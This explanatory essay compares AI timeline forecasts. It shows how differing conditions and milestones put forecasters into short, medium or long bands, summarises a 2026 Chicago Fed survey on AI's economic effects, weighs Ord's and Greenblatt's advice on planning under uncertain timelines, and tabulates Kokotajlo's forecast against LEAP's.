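People can also land in different bands because they answered under different conditions. Suppose that at the end of 2026 an invented forecaster believes the following about a machine that can do any desk job:

- If nobody slows development, there is a 50% chance that the machine will exist by the end of 2031, and five chances in six that it will exist by the end of 2038.
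- There is a 40% chance that governments will slow development, in which case the machine won't exist before 2050.
- Once it exists, its running cost will take two years to fall to five times a worker's pay.
- A panel of experts will need another two years before most of them agree that it has arrived.

| Question | Median | Years away | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| When will it exist, if nobody slows development? | 2031 | 5 | Short |
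| When will it exist, allowing for a slowdown? | 2038 | 12 | Medium |
| When will it also be cheap enough? | 2040 | 14 | Medium |
| When will most of the panel agree? | 2042 | 16 | Long |

The second date is 2038 because the 60% chance of no slowdown, multiplied by five-sixths, is exactly 50%. A reader who saw the first and last answers under two different names would think the two people disagreed about AI by eleven years.

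Real forecasts differ in all these ways. Lifland and colleagues assume no deliberate slowdown, and respondents to the HLMI question had to assume that science would continue uninterrupted. LEAP's question includes a cost limit and requires a panel verdict, which make the forecast date later. Its forecasters also assume arrival this century, which makes the date earlier.

Different conditions can hide a disagreement as well as create one. Zvi Mowshowitz's odds for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) assume that nobody slows development. Metaculus users aren't told to assume this, so their AGI forecasts have to allow for a slowdown. Both timelines are short, but that doesn't show how similar the forecasters' views of the technology are.

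Matching the conditions wouldn't make everyone agree, though. RAND concludes in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that definitions explain only some of the disagreement. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data still often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

### Agreeing on the AI and disagreeing on its effects

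Two people can also expect the same AI in the same year and disagree about its effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of experts' disagreement is of this kind. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Participants estimated the chances of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, using scenarios much like LEAP's. They also forecast growth, employment and inequality, first overall and then assuming each scenario came true.

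In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. The average economist gave this a 14% chance. Even if this happened, the median economist expected the US economy to grow by 3.3% a year in the late 2020s, compared with 2.5% in the overall forecast, and by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. In their written reasons, economists most often argued that technologies such as electricity took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and an ageing population. The short band would therefore group people who expect upheaval with an economist who accepts one of the earliest AGI dates but expects growth no faster than in the decades after the Second World War.

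The researchers then broke down the total variance (spread) of the economists' forecasts by source. For growth up to 2030, about 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in a given scenario, and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the share in a given scenario contributed 39.7%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen contributed 0.2%.

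A rough calculation shows why the last figure is so small. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. They expected growth to be about one percentage point higher in that scenario than in the others. Raising its chance from 6.7% to 20% therefore adds only about 0.13 points to expected growth. By comparison, when they assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

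The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues concede that their method could miss some of this disagreement. Each scenario combines mental work with robotics, so two economists might picture quite different machines when they imagine rapid progress. The economists' written reasons suggest this was a small problem, since those who departed from the description mostly did so in the same direction, towards better thinking and slower robots. The calculation also treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, so it counts any disagreement about which of the two is more likely as disagreement about economics. Correcting this would probably change the result by only a percentage point or two.

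The choice of participants is a bigger reason for caution. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, of whom 147 completed the survey. They acknowledge that their sample may not include the people in the AI industry with the most extreme expectations. They also acknowledge that the historical data on the survey page may have pulled forecasts towards past values. AI specialists expected growth of 5.3% in the late 2040s under rapid progress, well above the economists' 3.5% but far below the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. The finding is therefore good evidence about how economists disagree with each other, but Cunningham could still be right about the disagreement between economists and the heads of AI companies.

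LEAP provides some further support for the finding. In February 2026, its panellists thought the rapid scenario more likely than participants in the Chicago study had, but they made similar economic forecasts.

People who make similar forecasts about AI and the economy may still support different policies. The public's forecasts for growth and employment were close to the economists', but 57% of the public supported a guaranteed government job for anyone who wants one, compared with 14% of economists.

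### Planning without choosing a camp

Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that most people should plan for a wide range of dates rather than adopt short or long timelines. One reason is that well-informed people disagree, so anyone who chooses a narrow range has to assume that almost everyone else is wrong. The other is that the best-known members of each camp have wide ranges themselves. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave TED-AI a 28% chance of arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. Ord's own 80% range for transformative AI is three to a hundred years, with a median of 2038.

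Ord warns officials against using this uncertainty as an excuse. If experts give a volcano a 20% chance of erupting next year, the mayor of the town below can't assume it won't. Waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they may agree only once it is too late to do much. He therefore wants governments and universities to prepare more for an early arrival.

Forethought's essay gives people who already work on AI risks nearly the opposite advice. They may be neglecting the chance that AI arrives late, after the world has changed a good deal. By 2035 other companies may be in the lead, and China may have learned to make its own advanced chips. Ord also thinks slow projects lose less of their value than people assume. He gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so a book that needs five years keeps about 80% of its expected value. If someone's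 best option would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses it remains their best option about half the time.

Greenblatt agreed with much of this in a comment on the essay but still thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. Work aimed at the next few years is easier to design, because less will have changed by then. He also thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous, so the same effort can do more good. And work aimed at an early arrival usually stays useful if AI comes late, while work designed for a late arrival is less likely to help if AI comes early.

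This reply is stronger when resources are limited. A funder can support fifty projects with different deadlines, but a person can usually take only one job, and a parliament either passes a law this year or doesn't. Suppose someone has to choose between two projects with these invented values.

| | AI arrives within five years | AI arrives later | Expected value at a 20% chance of early arrival | Expected value at a 50% chance |
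|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick project | 10 | 4 | 5.2 | 7 |
| Slow project | 0 | 12 | 9.6 | 6 |

The slow project is clearly better at Ord's 20% chance of early arrival, and the quick one is slightly better at Greenblatt's 50%. The choice changes at 44%. So this person does have to bet, as Greenblatt's side would insist, but can bet sensibly while very unsure of the date. The choice depends on the chance that AI arrives before the slow project yields its benefits, which a band doesn't give. Ord and Greenblatt may also disagree less than their percentages suggest, because AI research could be automated some time before AI transforms the world.

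Ord's advice suits governments and large funders better than individuals. The news since the spring has made it riskier to neglect an early arrival. But even in November, Lifland and colleagues gave TED-AI only a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, so a later arrival was about as likely.

### A fuller comparison

To compare two forecasts, a reader needs a single milestone and the conditions attached to it, the 10%, 50% and 90% dates, the method, and the date of the forecast. One reader of the Forethought essay complained that Ord's milestone was too vague, because AI might become able to take over the world years before or after it makes half of all people unemployable. Ord replied that exact tests make forecasters think hard about cases that hardly affect what anyone should do. Someone asked when AI could replace 99% of remote jobs, for example, has to think about the last 1%, such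 as jobs that the law reserves for people. This is a fair defence of a vague milestone for planning, but an exact one is better for comparing forecasters, because otherwise each of them answers a slightly different question.

Published forecasts rarely share a milestone exactly, but the two below are close.

| | Kokotajlo | LEAP's median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every desk job |
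| Conditions | Unclear whether it allows for a deliberate slowdown | On sale, costs at most five times human labour, and most of the panel agrees |
| 10% date | 2027 | Before 2039 |
| 50% date | 2030 | About 2057 (2050 if AGI comes before 2100) |
| 90% date | After 2050 | After 2100, or never |
| Method | A model, adjusted by judgement | Judgements of a paid panel |
| Date of forecast | Early 2026 | April and May 2026 |
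| Band | Short | Long |

Kokotajlo's milestone requires more ability, while LEAP's has more conditions, so the differences partly offset each other. The two ranges also overlap for more than a decade. Ranges can overlap even when people disagree strongly, though Ord treats overlaps like this as a sign that the camps are closer than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo's forecast gives about a 76% chance of arrival by January 2037, while the median LEAP expert gives about 20% by 2039. LEAP's extra conditions can hardly explain all of that gap, so the two probably disagree about the technology.

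Both forecasts were several months old when METR reported on Anthropic in November. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates earlier, so Kokotajlo's column is out of date. The LEAP column may be too, but the panel has published no newer AGI date.

The column for a survey or panel needs one more row, showing the spread of its members' answers. Adamczewski recommends showing this range, with very high confidence that it improves on the usual presentation but only moderate confidence in combining the HLMI and FAOL questions. Without this row, readers of the LEAP column can't tell whether the panel mostly agrees or is split, for example between 2030 and never.

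All this is a lot to say in conversation. In the comments on Ord's essay, one reader proposed giving just the 25%, 50% and 75% dates, since American teenagers already cope with the test-score ranges that colleges publish. Another doubted that most people would follow even three numbers. Ord suggested a sentence instead: leading forecasters can't rule out arrival before 2030 and think it will probably happen before 2040. This is more informative than "short" or "medium", but it fits Ord's own forecast better than the LEAP panel's, whose median expert thinks AGI will probably not have arrived by 2040.
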